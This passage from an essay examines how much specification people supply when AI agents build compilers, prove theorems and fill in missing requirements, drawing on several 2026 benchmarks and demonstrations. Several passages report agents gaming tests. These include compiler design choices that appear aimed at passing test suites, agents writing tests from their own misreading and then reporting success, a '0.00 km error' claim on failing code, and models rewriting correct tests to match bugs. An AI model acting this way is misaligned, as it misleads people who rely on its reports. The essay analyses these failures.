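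This is impressive work, and the agent did all the programming, but it didn't have to decide what any of the 40 commands should do or how to handle strange input. Gotree's developers had already made those decisions, and the agent could look up most of the answers by running the program. The estimate of 2 to 17 weeks is for rebuilding gotree from the same materials, so it doesn't include the time its developers spent working out what biologists needed.

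The models may also have seen gotree's code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt several programs they didn't seem to have memorised, and failed to rebuild others that they did seem to have memorised. Epoch AI concludes that memory wasn't the main reason for the results, but can't rule out that it helped.

*SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this risk by having agents work in MoonBit, a new programming language with little existing code to copy. Its 22 tasks include writing a decoder for ZIP files and a program that analyses C code. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 19 tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 15, although the researchers estimate that each task would take an experienced developer weeks or months. So agents can build substantial software from a good specification even when they probably can't reproduce a finished version from their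 training data.

The specifications in SWE-AGI are very good, and few people who delegate work could offer as much help as it gives the agent. Each task comes with the official standard or reference documents, a statement of the goal that covers unusual cases and errors, declarations of the functions to write, and a tenth of the tests. The agent can also submit its work repeatedly and learn each time whether it has passed the hidden tests.

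METR has suggested that agents do better on MirrorCode than on its own time-horizon tasks because MirrorCode provides a precise specification that they can check their work against. Another possibility it raised is that AI companies already train models on similar tasks. A later analysis of METR's data tested a range of explanations for why agents are much better at some tasks than others. GPT-5.4 graded each task on about 25 properties, such as whether the agent could cheaply check its own score and whether known methods were enough to solve it. The analyst then calculated

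difference = actual success rate − success rate predicted from human time

for each task, averaged over four models. If being able to check its score helps an agent, tasks that allow this should tend to have positive differences.

The analysis found little support for any of the explanations. The three properties the analyst chose in advance as most promising had small and uncertain effects, one of them in the wrong direction. Of the other properties, only the sufficiency of known methods had a significant effect in the expected direction, and that effect was barely significant and appeared on only one of several measures.

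This is weak evidence against METR's suggestion. METR designed all its time-horizon tasks to be well specified and automatically gradable, so comparing them reveals little about how much those qualities matter. The analyst also thinks the effect may be much stronger outside METR's tasks. A more direct test would be to withhold MirrorCode's documentation or its example tests and see how many of the programs agents could still rebuild.

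## What people supplied in well-known demonstrations

The best-known demonstrations of AI agents differ greatly in what people gave the agents. In February 2026, agents built a C compiler, and the researcher in charge put most of his effort into tests and feedback for them. That October, an Anthropic model found a faster algorithm for a famous logic problem without anyone guiding its search. Only the compiler needed a long specification, mainly because a compiler has to be right in thousands of separate cases, while one sentence can state what the algorithm has to achieve.

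### A C compiler built by 16 agents

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 agents write a compiler, which translates programs written in the language C into instructions a processor can run. The agents used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced about 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processors, and it passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

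Carlini described the goal briefly. He wanted an optimising compiler, written from scratch, that was compatible with the existing compiler GCC, could compile the Linux kernel and could support several kinds of processor. He made a few design decisions but didn't explain how to implement them. His harness was a simple loop that started a new session whenever an agent finished a task. No agent was in charge of the others. Each chose its next task and claimed it by writing a small file, so that two agents wouldn't do the same work.

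He writes that most of his effort went into the tests, the environment and the feedback. The agents would solve whatever problem the tests defined, so the tests had to be nearly perfect. He looked for good test suites that other people had written, and wrote scripts that tried to build open-source programs with the new compiler. He also watched the agents for mistakes, and wrote new tests when he saw a new kind. Near the end of the project, agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so he set up stricter automatic checks on the code they submitted.

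He also had to adapt the tests to the agents. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, so his tests printed a few lines and saved the rest to a file that the agent could search. Agents also have no sense of time and would spend hours running tests, so he added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent ran the same sample every time, so it could see whether it had broken something. The samples differed between agents, so together they covered every file.

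This arrangement stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel. A test suite has hundreds of separate failures to share out, but compiling the kernel is one big task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini got them moving again by using GCC as a reference implementation:

1. A script compiles most of the kernel's files with GCC, chosen at random, and the remaining files with Claude's compiler.
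2. If the resulting kernel works, Claude's compiler handled its files correctly.
3. If the kernel fails, the script compiles some of those files with GCC instead and tries again, which narrows down where the fault is.
4. An agent repairs the compiler so that it handles the faulty file.

If each round cleared half of the suspected files, ten rounds would be enough to find one bad file among 1,000. Different agents could now work on different files. Some bugs appeared only when Claude's compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those required another technique.

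Earlier models did much worse on the same project. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Carlini kept improving the tests as he went, so the comparison isn't strict, but it suggests good tests weren't enough without a strong model.

Opus 4.6 had limits as well. One step in starting Linux on x86 processors requires code of at most 32 kilobytes, but Claude's compiler produced more than 60, so GCC handles that step instead. Carlini tried hard to fix this and other faults, but the fixes often broke something else. He had also asked for an optimising compiler and assigned one agent to make the compiled code efficient, but that code is still less efficient than GCC's with all optimisations turned off.

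### What compiler experts found

In *The Claude C Compiler*, Chris Lattner (2026) reviews the project's source code and history. Lattner built Clang, another C compiler, and helped create the tradition that Claude drew on. He finds that the first major change to the code laid out almost all of the basic architecture and followed textbook practice. He compares the result to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project, and sees nothing new in it.

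Lattner thinks the model had learned from the code of GCC and of LLVM, the project that includes Clang, and that it effectively translated large parts of them into the programming language Rust. The agents had no internet access, but the model could still draw on what it had learned in training. The developers of GCC therefore contributed twice, once through the training data and once through the program that Carlini used as a reference. Lattner doesn't criticize Claude for this, since he learned from GCC himself.

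He was more worried by signs that the agents had aimed to pass the tests. Several design choices looked to him like ways to satisfy the test suite, where a person would have built something more general. He expected the compiler to do badly on programs unlike those in its tests.

John Regehr (2026) tested this by fuzzing the compiler, which means feeding it large numbers of randomly generated inputs. His research group makes two fuzzers, YARPGen and Csmith, that generate random C programs. YARPGen can compute what each program should print. Csmith can't, so its users compile each program in two ways and compare the results. Both are used to find miscompilations, in which a compiler gives no warning but produces a program that behaves in a way the rules of C don't allow. In an earlier trial, Claude's compiler had miscompiled 5 of 101 programs from YARPGen and 14 of 101 from Csmith.

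One of the bugs involved unsigned integers, which can't be negative. In a 32-bit unsigned integer, −8 wraps round to 4,294,967,288, but Claude's compiler could treat it as an ordinary −8. Regehr says most of the bugs were the kind someone would make by writing a C compiler without reading the language standard closely. The standard is a written specification that settles these cases, but the agents' tests hadn't caught the mistakes.

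Regehr used a tool to cut each failing program down to a few lines. He then gave it to Codex and asked for a repair and a new test. After 11 repairs, he ran about 200,000 more programs from each fuzzer and found no miscompilations. If every program from a fuzzer has the same chance *p* of exposing a bug, the chance of finding none in 200,000 tests is

(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰’⁰⁰⁰.

This falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 1 in 67,000, so the failure rate on such programs is probably below 1 in 67,000. The rate was previously about 1 in 20 for YARPGen and 1 in 7 for Csmith.

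The original compiler failed outside its tests, as Lattner said, but the faults were easier to repair than his criticism suggests. Regehr points out that the compiler could have been so specialised to its tests that no small set of changes would have made it work more generally. He still expects more bugs in parts of C that his fuzzers don't cover.

Regehr did very little work on each repair. He doesn't program in Rust, and gave Codex no guidance beyond the short failing programs and two good compilers to compare against. His fuzzers and those compilers could supply as many test cases as he wanted. His expertise mattered when one of the shortened programs contained "undefined behaviour", meaning the C standard doesn't determine what the program should do. Codex tried to fix the compiler to suit that program and went badly wrong. Regehr noticed and threw the change away, which someone who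 knew less about C might not have done.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

A formal proof can cover every possible input, whereas even 200,000 successful tests can't rule out a failure on the next one. Someone writes a property of a program in a precise language, and a person or an agent then writes a proof that the program has it. A small program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, observes that this suits language models well, because it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense. The checker rejects it and the agent has to try again.

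Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). Anthropic did this with Theorem, a formal methods company. Such proofs used to take experts years. Claude wrote 180 million lines of them, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), and in the process found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

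The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software. To fuzz a library, somebody has to write a small test program that passes random data to some of its functions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 such starting points. For each one, the property is roughly this:

*For every input smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.*

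The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

Nobody had to write a separate description of what each library does, because the property is the same for all of them and the existing test programs determine which code it applies to. The only part that varies is the assertions, which are lines where a programmer states something that should always be true at that point, for instance that a list isn't empty. The libraries' developers had written some of the specification themselves, probably without expecting anyone to prove it.

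This specification is easy to write because it requires little of the code. An image library that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it. The proofs also don't cover larger inputs or functions that the test programs never call. They describe the code's behaviour on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so they hold for a real machine only as far as the model matches it.

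### A valid proof of the wrong thing

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the stated property, but it doesn't check whether that property is the one people wanted. The colleague in the customer list example would have this problem if he asked an agent for a program that provably exports the right file. He might first specify that nobody in the file has declined marketing email. A program that always exports an empty file meets this specification, and an agent could easily prove it.

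He could fix this by adding that the file must include every paying customer who hasn't declined. The agent's proof would then depend on his definition of "paying customers", and if he had forgotten about refunds, it would cover a program that includes refunded customers. He would also have to define "declined", probably by naming a field in the database. The program would pass the computer's check and still send the mailing to someone who had declined by phone.

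Tests have the same weakness, but a proof may make people more confident and so less likely to look for what is missing. Writing a property is still usually much quicker than writing its proof. Writing properties works best for requirements that nearly everyone shares and can state exactly, such as never crashing. A company's own rules are harder to specify, because somebody has to remember them all before the agent starts.

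### Two lines that define success

In mathematics, the property can be very short and the proof extremely long. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics until November 2026, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ, which takes a complex number (one with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. Knowing where the function equals zero helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

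The proof is in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, gives its length as 17 million lines, probably more Lean than people have ever written. The statement takes two lines. In words, it is:

*If ζ(s) = 0, and s is not 1 or any of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½.*

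The formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, so Alpöge didn't have to write it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers used this statement to check the proof within a day. They put it in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several proof checkers then accepted the proof. Mathematician Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems rest on only the three standard axioms.

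Even a two-line statement can go wrong. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* describes how the mathematician David Loeffler first announced a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis that made no exception for the number 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has an arbitrary one there. If that value had been 0, the number 1 would have been a counterexample, since its real part isn't ½, and the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Two other mathematicians pointed this out. The value turned out to be about −0.977, so the omission would have done no harm, but only someone who knew how Mathlib had built the function could tell.

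The two lines also depend on definitions of the zeta function and complex numbers that people had already written in Lean. Someone delegating work in a field without such a library would have to supply its definitions too.

Comparing the lengths of the statement and the proof doesn't show how people and agents divided the work. Five days after Alpöge's release, his colleague Luke Sernau published a version that kept the wording of the statement but was about 76,000 lines long, less than a two-hundredth of the original length.

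### Guiding the search for a proof

Alpöge's main contribution was guidance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from the note he published with the proof. In the note, he says he had Claude working on combining two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simplified "toy" problem, and he steered the work towards the right counterpart of that problem for the zeta function. From then on, he writes, "Claude began to leave me in awe."

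In his example, they had to apply an advanced construction, a theta lift, many times in a row. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* theta lifts. He expects this to astonish other mathematicians and says Claude made tens of similar suggestions.

Parnas, the computer scientist whose argument Brooks repeated, said that people usually have to specify how to solve a problem as well as the problem itself. In this demonstration, a person supplied the problem and part of the method. Nobody knew the answer beforehand, so he couldn't have been leading Claude to it, as people did with the horse Clever Hans. But his guidance included knowledge about the problem, so by Kambhampati's test he deserves much of the credit.

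Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI couldn't have found the proof on its own. He says Alpöge worked with Claude for months and didn't simply tell it to solve the problem.

Somebody had tried nearly that in August, with a short request to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Anthropic reports that Claude didn't find a proof, but it did raise the proven minimum share of the relevant zeros with a real part of ½ from 41.6% to 67.2%. The failure is consistent with Marcus's view, but it was one attempt, three months earlier, so it is weak evidence of what a later model could do alone.

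People wrote very little of the text that guided the August run. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* describes one agent that worked for three and a half hours on instructions from another copy of Claude. The instructions recommended an approach that didn't work. The agent then used the same mathematical object in a way the instructions hadn't suggested and reached a new result. The bad suggestion about the method wasted some time but didn't prevent the result, because it left the goal unchanged.

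Claude needed even less guidance to translate a known proof into Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in 1995. Anthropic says people sometimes encouraged the agents or gave an opinion on priorities, but they contributed no mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the one line stating the theorem. The agents wrote and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

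Nobody had to check that each of those intermediate theorems was the right one to prove, as long as together they established the final statement. Many parts of a compiler do need that check, because users depend on them directly. However, the agents had enormous help with the method, since Wiles and later mathematicians had already worked out why the theorem is true.

### An algorithm found without guidance

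The 3-SAT problem is to determine whether a set of on-off switches can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts for *n* switches, which is a 31-digit number for 100 switches. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the number of steps grows exponentially even for the fastest algorithm, at about 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed *c* greater than zero.

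Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*. The algorithm can also count how many settings meet the conditions. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with "no human input". It wrote 14 million tokens in the process, a tenth of what the agents wrote while building the C compiler. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

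"No human input" describes the search. People had invented the problem, stated the hypothesis and developed much of the mathematics that the algorithm uses, and the paper cites 92 earlier works. But nobody gave the model a promising idea to start from, whereas Alpöge did so for the Riemann hypothesis. There were other such successes. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine article that contrasts Alpöge's months of guidance with the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

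People did some of the work after the discovery. An OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis on the same day as Anthropic's. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) relays a report in *Science* that the first version of OpenAI's proof was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it.

Writing the formal statement took more care than the one-sentence version suggests, because stating an algorithm's running time in Lean requires first defining a computer. Both companies' Lean proofs used a simplified theoretical machine, while their papers gave running times for a more ordinary one. Outside researchers later connected the two.

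OpenAI's Lean theorem also differed slightly from the one in its paper. Leaving out constant factors, the exponents were

paper: *n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*)

Lean: *n* · (log log *n*)² / √(log *n*).

The second is larger, so the Lean proof guarantees a somewhat slower algorithm. Either is enough to refute the hypothesis, because both shrink towards zero relative to *n* as *n* grows. The proof checker couldn't have flagged the difference, because it doesn't take the paper as input. Anthropic kept its statement file short so that a reader could compare it with the paper.

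### Why the compiler needed so much more

People had to supply far more of the specification for the compiler than for the Riemann hypothesis, which needed only two correct lines. The rules of C are long and full of special cases, and real programs such as Linux also rely on behavior specific to GCC. No single sentence could specify all of this, so Carlini and the developers before him had to define success one test at a time. Regehr's fuzzers then found cases that the tests had missed.

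The models differed too, which makes the contrast look sharper than it is. The mathematical results came eight or nine months after the compiler, and a current model would probably need less help from Carlini to build one. But the compiler would still have to satisfy the same users, whose programs depend on the same special cases.

Determining the correct result for each case doesn't always require much new human work. Regehr could produce test cases with almost no effort because he had fuzzers to generate them and other compilers to compare results against. The manager who wants a customer list has no such tools, except perhaps an old export script to compare against, so somebody has to think of cases such as refunds.

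People can contribute a lot even when the specification is short. Alpöge supplied ideas about the method, which can be much harder to find than a statement of the problem. The table therefore separates the goal from the other kinds of help.

| Demonstration | Statement of the goal | Tests, references and known methods | Other human help | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | A short description and a few design points | Existing test suites, Carlini's own tests, GCC | Carlini improved the tests and assigned roles as problems appeared | Designed, wrote and debugged about 100,000 lines of code |
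| Repairs to the compiler | A request to fix each bug | Short failing programs from fuzzers, GCC and LLVM | Regehr discarded one bad repair | Fixed 11 bugs and wrote tests for them |
| 123 software libraries | One no-crash property for all of them | Existing fuzz-test programs, a model of the processor and Linux | Theorem's expertise in formal methods | Wrote 180 million lines of proof and found bugs |
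| Fermat's Last Theorem | One line | Published proofs, Mathlib | Occasional comments on priorities | Wrote 13 million lines of Lean, including the intermediate theorems |
| Riemann hypothesis | Two lines, already in Mathlib | Mathlib, earlier number theory | Months of guidance from Alpöge | Found many of the key steps and helped write the formal proof |
| 3-SAT algorithm | A hypothesis from 1999 | Earlier work on algorithms | None during the search, then help with presentation | Found the core algorithm |

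## Whether agents can find the missing requirements themselves

Better agents could reduce the specification burden, as many people expect, by asking about whatever the delegator left out or by writing the specification for her. An agent given the one-line request for a customer list could ask whether refunded invoices count, so the manager wouldn't have to think of the case herself. For this to work, the agent has to notice the gap, the manager has to know the answer, and the agent then has to build what she said.

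### How often agents ask

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, tested whether agents ask for missing information during long tasks. They took tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, from MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools, and from TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work. They thinned each task as follows:

1. A language model splits the request into pieces of information and labels each one as goal, constraint, input or context.
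2. The model scores each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (whether the task would fail without it) and for guessability (whether an agent could infer it). The piece's priority is criticality × (1 − guessability).
3. The software deletes one or two pieces, favouring those with high priority.
4. Agents attempt the thinned task several times, to show whether the deletion always causes failure, sometimes does, or makes no difference.

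The last step also catches deletions that leave a complete but different task. If a request for users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request for "all users", an agent that returns everyone hasn't missed anything.

This produced 285 thinned tasks. Agents attempted them with and without a tool called ask_user, which sends a question to a language model playing the user. That model has the original request, but it answers only questions about the deleted pieces and otherwise tells the agent to use its own judgement.

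The table gives the results for MCP-Atlas, where a task counts as solved if the agent succeeds at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Full request | Thinned, no questions | Thinned, with questions | Runs in which it asked | Points gained per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% | 0.16 |
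| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |

The last column divides the rise in success by the number of questions asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions in 300 runs and gained 32 points, or 0.17 points per question. GPT-5.2 gained just as much but asked far more questions.

By asking questions, models recovered between 43% and 67% of their lost score, depending on the model. The true loss is probably a little smaller than the measured one, because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had already solved at least once, and some of those successes would have been lucky.

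Agents asked for missing details much less often on coding tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash never asked, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro asked in about one run in nine. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. The other models may have relied on finding the answer in the code, which sometimes worked, since Sonnet solved 79% of the underspecified tasks without help. In the simulated office, asking improved every model's results by only 4 to 7 points, even though GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs.

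Agents that could ask questions sometimes did better when more information had been deleted. Opus 4.5 solved 74% of the MCP-Atlas tasks missing one piece of information and 81% of those missing two. The comparison is loose because these were different tasks, but AM-Bench's estimates also suggested that agents are more likely to ask about an obvious gap. Pu and colleagues note that a vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to confidently assume something wrong, whereas a deletion might have prompted a question.

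### When a question is worth the interruption

A question costs the delegator time and attention, and the work may stop until she answers. If *p* is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, *L* is the cost of a wrong guess and *c* is the cost of asking, the agent should ask when

*pL* > *c*.

Suppose the manager needs two minutes to answer a question about refunds and an hour to repair a mailing that went to the wrong people. The agent should then ask the manager whenever its guess has more than a 1 in 30 chance of being wrong. That chance is hard to estimate, and an agent that hasn't noticed there is a decision to make will act as if the chance were zero.

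Pu and colleagues varied how disruptive questions would seem by adding a sentence or two about the user to Sonnet's instructions. When they described a busy executive who should not be disturbed over minor details, Sonnet asked 124 questions in 300 runs, and its average progress through the tasks rose by 16.7 points. With no description, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When they described a supervisor sitting beside it and waiting to help, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. The 62 extra questions in the second setting added about 0.11 points each, and the next 80 added only 0.03 each. Sonnet evidently prioritized its more useful questions, so a delegator can avoid many interruptions, with little loss of progress, by telling the agent she is busy.

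A language model that judged the exchanges found fault with how GPT-5.2 asked its questions in 97% of the runs where it asked any, most often because it packed several questions into one. The judge also found some questions unnecessary in 38% of those runs.

These results are optimistic because the simulated user always knew the answer. A manager who has never thought about refunds may have to find out, and may get it wrong. The models are also old. Newer ones benefited from asking questions in SWE-Clar, but the simulated client there also had the full requirements. Li and colleagues had another model check each reply against those requirements before the agent received it.

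### Turning answers into working software

An agent can learn a requirement and still fail to build it. In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured separately how well agents learn requirements and how well they build them. They wrote full descriptions of 480 open-source programs in 12 programming languages, then cut them from an average of 6,764 tokens to short requests averaging 276. The agent had to build each program from the short request, and could ask up to 16 questions of a simulated client who answered only from prepared notes.

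Claude Opus 4.8 passed the most tests (38.2%) and uncovered 69.6% of the hidden requirements. GPT-5.5 uncovered more requirements (73.7%) but passed slightly fewer tests (37.2%). No model passed every test for more than 13 of the 480 programs.

Letting the agent ask more questions didn't reliably help. On 50 of the smaller programs, the model GLM-5.1 passed 22.9% of the tests with 8 questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24. It uncovered the most requirements with 24. Peng and colleagues also tried attaching all the client's answers to the short request before the agent started. Four of the six models still did worse than with the full description, which contained the information in a more orderly form.

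GLM-5.1 improved most when it had example tests it could run. It could already get the same examples by asking the client, but when Peng and colleagues put them in its workspace as files, its pass rate rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, even though it uncovered slightly fewer requirements. Running the tests showed it where its program was wrong, so it didn't have to remember an answer from hours earlier and work out how to check it.

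*SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion about where agents fail. It tested six models in three harnesses on 163 bug fixes and new features from existing Python and Java projects. The agents, which couldn't ask questions, solved 31.5% of the tasks on average. The best pairing, Kimi K3 in the OpenCode harness, solved 49.7%.

The researchers used the developers' discussion, fix and tests to list the requirements that each request left implicit, about 4.5 per task. One request was to stop OpenRefine, a data-cleaning tool, from stripping spaces when it imports tab-separated files. The same code also imports comma-separated files, and an unstated requirement was to leave those imports unchanged. A language model then compared each failed attempt with the list and a reference plan, and recorded the earliest stage at which the agent went wrong.

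Missed requirements were the largest cause of failure for most pairings, accounting for 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs. Faulty code accounted for 7.4% to 37.4%, and faulty planning for 5.5% to 17.8%. The counting rule raises the figure for requirements, however, because a run in which the agent both missed a requirement and wrote faulty code counts only as a missed requirement. Some of the listed requirements also concern names and code structure, which the benchmark audits showed an agent sometimes cannot infer.

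The split also depends on the harness. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved about 40% of the tasks in both Codex and Claude Code, but missed requirements accounted for 26.4% of its runs in Codex and 40.5% in Claude Code.

The difference in task size helps reconcile the two benchmarks. A fix to an existing program is often a few lines long, so understanding what to change is much of the work. Building a whole program means implementing dozens of requirements across thousands of lines of code, and an agent that has collected most of those requirements can still make many mistakes.

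### Requirements that arrive after the work has started

Questions at the start can't uncover a requirement that the delegator hasn't thought of yet. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) traced the requirements of coding tasks back to the messages where developers stated them. In 87.6% of the tasks, at least one message after the first contributed to the requirements. About 14% of the tasks spanned more than one session.

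Jiang and colleagues studied the effects of such late additions in 3,553 recorded sessions from SWE-chat. Daniel Vaughan's *The 2× Rework Tax* (2026) summarises their results. In 18% to 22% of the sessions they could follow from a clean start, the user stated at least one new requirement after the agent had begun editing. Over the five edits after a new requirement, the agent deleted or replaced an average of 57.5 lines of its own code. After comparable edits without a new requirement in the same sessions, the average was 29.4.

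The twofold difference is uncertain. With stricter matching, the ratio fell to 1.66, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.97 to 2.71, which just includes 1, or no difference. The method for detecting discarded lines was also crude, and in a check, only 40% of the lines it flagged had really been invalidated. The line counts are therefore too high, but the ratio could still be accurate if the errors were equally common in both groups.

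Jiang and colleagues also tested two agents on 25 tasks, stating a constraint either at the start or in a second round. Agents that learned of it late rewrote 9.3 lines in the second round, compared with 0.1 for agents told at the start, and their final work passed 92.9% of the tests instead of 95.0%. Warning an agent that a constraint was coming made no clear difference.

An agent can rewrite nine lines in seconds, so these penalties are small, at least on small tasks. A delegator who is watching may save time by letting the agent start and then correcting it, instead of spending half an hour trying to anticipate everything. The larger danger is that she never notices the missing requirement.

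Vaughan thinks a question at the start would have brought out most of these late requirements. The researchers attributed 82.1% of them to the user's preferences and only 16.0% to seeing what the agent had built, and he infers that users could have stated their preferences earlier. But people often discover a preference while they think about a job, and the label doesn't show when these users discovered theirs. *D Vs. G Requirements* separates requirements that people could find before coding, given enough time, from those that emerge only when someone thinks about the system or uses it. A good interviewer can bring out the first kind, but the agent may have to build something to bring out the second.

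Agents can't deduce most of the requirements that users add later. In 89.3% of cases, the new requirement neither followed from what the user had already said nor contradicted it.

### When the agent drafts the rules

An agent can also draft the specification for the delegator to approve, but the delegator then has to read it carefully. Kiro, one of the tools Böckeler tried, produces a list of requirements, a design and a list of tasks before any code. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, she says that judging such tools fairly takes a lot of time, partly because the evaluator has to review and revise these documents with more than "a cursory glance". She was evaluating tools and didn't time anyone, but a delegator who relies on a draft has the same reading to do.

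Most of the experimental evidence on drafting is about tests. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026), models wrote small Python functions from short requests that left out some rules. One function, for example, forces a number into a range and should reject a range whose lower limit is above its upper limit. Another model then wrote tests, and the first model used any failures to repair its code. Hidden, handwritten tests determined whether the final code was correct.

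On the eight main tasks, 30 of the 48 first attempts contained bugs. The researchers changed only what the test writer received.

| What the test writer received | Bugs caught | Final code correct |
|---|---|---|
| The request | 0 of 30 | 38% |
| The request, with twice as many tests | 3 of 30 | 42% |
| The request and advice to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 of 30 | 60% |
| The request and a numbered list of rules | 30 of 30 | 100% |

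Without any tests, 38% of the programs were correct, so tests written from the request alone did not help. The format of the rules mattered little. A test writer given the same rules written as an ordinary paragraph caught 27 bugs, while one that made its own list of behaviours to test without seeing the rules caught 2.

A test writer with the rules predictably beats one without them, since the hidden tests checked those rules. Haeri and Ghelichi also deliberately chose tasks with missing rules, and on eight tasks where the difficulty lay in the algorithm, the models made no mistakes for tests to catch. The experiment is still useful because it shows that people contributed the rules, which models couldn't reliably supply even though they could plan and write the tests and repair the code. When Haeri and Ghelichi had a model derive rules from the request, it recovered only part of the benefit,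 because it mostly restated the ordinary cases the request already described.

The rules also have to be complete and correct. When the researchers removed the rules about invalid inputs, the tests caught 6 bugs, down from 30. When they instead added a rule that defined a bug as correct behavior, the tests still caught all 30, but 17% of the tests passed only if the code gave the wrong answer.

### How an agent confirms its own misreading

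Tests that an agent writes for itself can make a mistake harder to find. Suppose the manager asks for everyone who has "paid an invoice in the past twelve months" and lets the agent do the rest:

1. The agent takes "paid" to mean that a payment arrived, whether or not the company later refunded it.
2. It drafts a rule saying that the list includes every customer with a payment in the period.
3. It writes a test from that rule, with a refunded customer in the sample data and the same customer in the expected file.
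4. It writes the program, which includes refunded customers and passes the test.
5. It reports that the program meets the specification and passes every test.

All of this is consistent, but the list is wrong. If a colleague later corrects the program, the test will fail, and an agent told to fix failing tests may put the mistake back.

Something similar happened in Haeri and Ghelichi's experiments. One function had to abbreviate lengths of time, so that one hour became "1h". Test writers that weren't given the rule about leaving out zeros wrote tests that required "1h 0m 0s", and the repairs then moved the code towards that answer. None of those programs ended up correct, whereas all of the programs tested against the rules did. In a system that repaired code and tests together, the model could rewrite a correct test to match faulty code. The researchers therefore never showed the main test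 writers the code, because a model that sees a bug tends to treat it as intended.

Such a test can look convincing even when the program is wrong. In one case in *SWE-Journey* (2026), an agent tested a program that handles positions by converting the positions to another coordinate system and back, and reported "0.00 km error". The program failed most of the hidden tests. A round trip can't reveal a mistake that cancels itself out. For example, someone who thinks a mile is 1.5 kilometres will convert 10 miles to 15 kilometres and back to exactly 10 miles.

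One can work out how much reassurance a passed test gives. Let *q* be the chance that the agent misread the request, and *d* the chance that the test exposes a misreading. If correct work always passes, the chance of a misreading after a pass is

*q*(1 − *d*) / (*q*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *q*).

Suppose the chance of a misreading, *q*, is 20%. If the agent wrote the test from the same misreading, the test can't expose it (*d* = 0), and the chance is still 20% after the test passes. If the test comes from elsewhere and would expose nine misreadings in ten (*d* = 0.9), the chance falls to about 2.4% after a pass. The agent's own tests are still useful for catching slips in the code.

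### Checks from outside

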